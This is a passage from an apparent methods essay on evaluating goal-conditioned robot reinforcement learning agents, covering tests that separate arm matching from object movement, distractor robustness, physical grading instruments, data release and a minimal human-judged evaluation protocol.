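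Researchers can also test the encoder before training an agent. In *Tracking Object Positions in Reinforcement Learning*, Cramer, Reiher and Trimpe (2024) studied encoders that turn an image into a set of points. For each object, they found the point that followed its true path most closely and counted the object as tracked if the error stayed below a limit. Their pushing task has a cube, a target marker and a robot hand. An encoder that missed only the cube would still track 67% of the objects, so the results for each object matter more than the average. The encoders that tracked objects best also led to the best reinforcement learning results, and training an encoder took about a tenth of the computation of training an agent. However, the agent used the points as observations, not to measure distance to a goal image.

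### Goals that tell the explanations apart

Random test goals often change the arm and the object together, which makes it hard to tell what the agent responded to. Pairs of goals that differ in only one respect are more informative. The pairs below all assume the same starting scene, with the object well outside the success tolerance.

| Test | An agent that only matches the arm | An agent that also moves the object |
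|---|---|---|
| Same arm pose, object at A or B | The object ends in the same place both times | The object ends at A for one goal and B for the other |
| Same object position, two arm poses | The hand follows the picture, but the object stays put | The object reaches its position both times |
| A goal that requires contact | The hand reaches its pose without touching the object | The hand touches the object and moves it to the goal |

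If the object ends in the same place for A and B, the agent may be ignoring it or may be unable to push it. The evaluator can investigate by encoding both goal images and measuring the distance between them. If that distance is almost the same as the distance between two pictures of an identical scene, the encoder hardly registers the object. If it is much larger, the fault is more likely to be in the agent's search or control.

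In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested learned value estimates for this confusion, using a scene with the gripper in its goal pose but the object in the wrong place. GC-IQL, a comparison method, predicted success, while their own method gave the scene a low value. Their method trains a network to distinguish states that follow an action from randomly chosen ones, so it learns which states the agent can reach instead of how similar two pictures look.

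In a simulator, evaluators could isolate the object's effect by moving only the arm in the final scene to its goal pose and rendering a new image. Any latent distance that remains comes from the objects. Luo and colleagues fixed their reward in a similar way, by moving the objects that the instruction didn't name back to their starting positions and scoring the new images. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9.

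Success rates also depend on the mix of test goals. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) uses 24 goal images: 6 of arm postures, 2 of the arm reaching a cube, 8 that require pushing and 8 that require picking up and placing. An agent that could only position its arm might pass a third of them, so a single average would be misleading. LEXA's two-bin environment has a similar mix of goals (reaching, moving one block and moving both), and *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* reports success for each goal as well as the average.

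For goals that require contact, a simulator can also record what the robot touched. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) did this in a test of general-purpose robot models without image goals. Robots became much more likely to touch only the wrong object when a distractor changed the expected positions, whereas they more often kept working on the right object when the distractor had the target's colour or shape. This suggests the robots had learned where the target usually was. However, a contact record, like a pickup count, doesn't show where the object ended up.

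#### Backgrounds and distractors

Changing the background or adding an irrelevant object tests whether the encoder relies on details that don't matter. On Push-T, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that success dropped sharply for most latent planners even under mild visual changes. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that LeWorldModel's success rate held up fairly well when the cube's colour or size changed. A different background colour or camera angle brought it close to the 48% achieved by random actions, while DINO-WM stayed near its normal rate.

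A new background can disrupt even an agent that handles objects well, so a drop in success doesn't show that the agent only matches its arm to the goal image. An evaluator can test the latent distance itself by putting the scene exactly in its goal state, changing only the background, and measuring the distance to the original goal image. If that distance exceeds the success threshold, the latent test rejects a correct outcome.

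The share of success that an agent keeps is also hard to interpret without a random-action control. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) reports that, with the largest number of moving distractors, its method kept 83.8% of its normal success rate, averaged over three tasks, while the comparison methods kept 42.0%. But a planner that fell from 80% to 48% on the cube task would have kept 60% of its success rate while doing no better than random actions. Absolute success rates can also change how models compare. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), one model started with a lower success rate than its rival (36% versus 48%) but did better on average under five visual changes.

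An agent may pass a distractor test without looking at the scene. *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that success on the cube task stayed the same even with the whole scene hidden or the camera turned away from the robot. The paper's explanation is that the actions control the gripper's position directly, so the planner needs only the goal embedding. Evaluators can check for this by covering the current view and leaving only the goal image.

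### Grading a physical robot

On a physical robot, instruments can supply the true positions, provided the team uses their readings only for grading.

Printed markers are a cheap way to measure an object's position. A camera estimates a marker's position and angle from its corners, and the evaluator calculates the object's position from those. If the marker is 10 cm from the object's centre, an angle error of 2° shifts the estimate by about 3.5 mm. A marker that the agent's camera can see may also make the object easier to encode, so the results may not apply to unmarked objects. Placing the marker where only the grading camera can see it avoids this problem.

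Motion capture uses several cameras to locate reflective markers on the object. It is usually more precise than a printed marker, but the equipment is expensive, needs calibration, and can lose track of the object when the arm blocks the view.

A second camera can work without markers. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a simulation study, finds the object in the final image by its colour and records its centre and area. The object must have a distinctive colour and be in full view. Perspective also causes errors. If a camera is 100 cm above a table and an object 30 cm to the side is 5 cm tall, the object's top appears about 1.6 cm too far out. This error largely cancels if the evaluator measures the goal with the same camera and the object ends up near the goal, but not if the object has fallen over.

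A team can measure an instrument's error by placing the object at 20 positions marked with a ruler. If the error is typically 0.5 cm and the success tolerance is 4 cm, the team should recheck by hand every episode with a measured final distance from the goal between 3.5 and 4.5 cm.

### What to release

If a team publishes one row per episode with the start, goal, seed, final positions of the hand and objects, and final latent distance, other researchers can rebuild the two-by-two table, try another threshold, or separate the hand from the object. Zhang and Li supply both the latent score and the true cost of every plan they executed, which allows this kind of reanalysis.

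Rows from the same episodes also allow paired comparisons. SALT solved every episode that LeWorldModel solved, plus 43 that LeWorldModel failed, which their success rates alone couldn't have shown.

Publishing seeds and evaluation code lets others repeat the test. Singh reports that rerunning the published evaluation reproduces every episode's outcome exactly. Configuration files may not be enough, because only the source code showed Singh four conventions that determined whether LeWorldModel trained properly, including the scaling of pixels and actions. Using the same seeds doesn't always give the same result, since Zhang and Li's MetaWorld episodes weren't identical when repeated. Publishing the final states keeps a record of how the original runs ended.

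Videos should show every test episode or a set chosen by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the first ten seeds. Luo and colleagues have posted one success, one wrong-object failure and one other failure for each condition on the physical robot, and say they will release all the trials. The examples show what each outcome looks like, but readers need the full set to check how often each one happened.

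### A minimum that doesn't need a simulator

Researchers could fairly object that this reporting is laborious and favours simulators. Measuring true error at every checkpoint is a lot to ask of a team with one robot, but grading only the final agent takes much less effort. The test Luo and colleagues run before training needs labels for 120 to 512 runs, which they consider feasible by hand, compared with 5,040 runs in a single training run.

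A reasonable minimum is 100 episodes with the final checkpoint, using goals chosen in advance that require an object to move. At the end of each episode, the team takes one picture with the agent's camera and another from a different angle. People who don't know the latent distance then judge the object and the hand separately. The paper reports the two-by-two table, with a threshold set on other episodes, and releases the pictures and verdicts. If a run and reset together take two minutes, the 100 episodes take less than three and a half hours.

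Even 20 episodes would be useful. If 16 passed the latent threshold and 5 of those were false positives, the 95% interval for the share of passes that were false would run from 14% to 56%. With 25 false positives among 80 passes, the interval would narrow to 22% to 42%.
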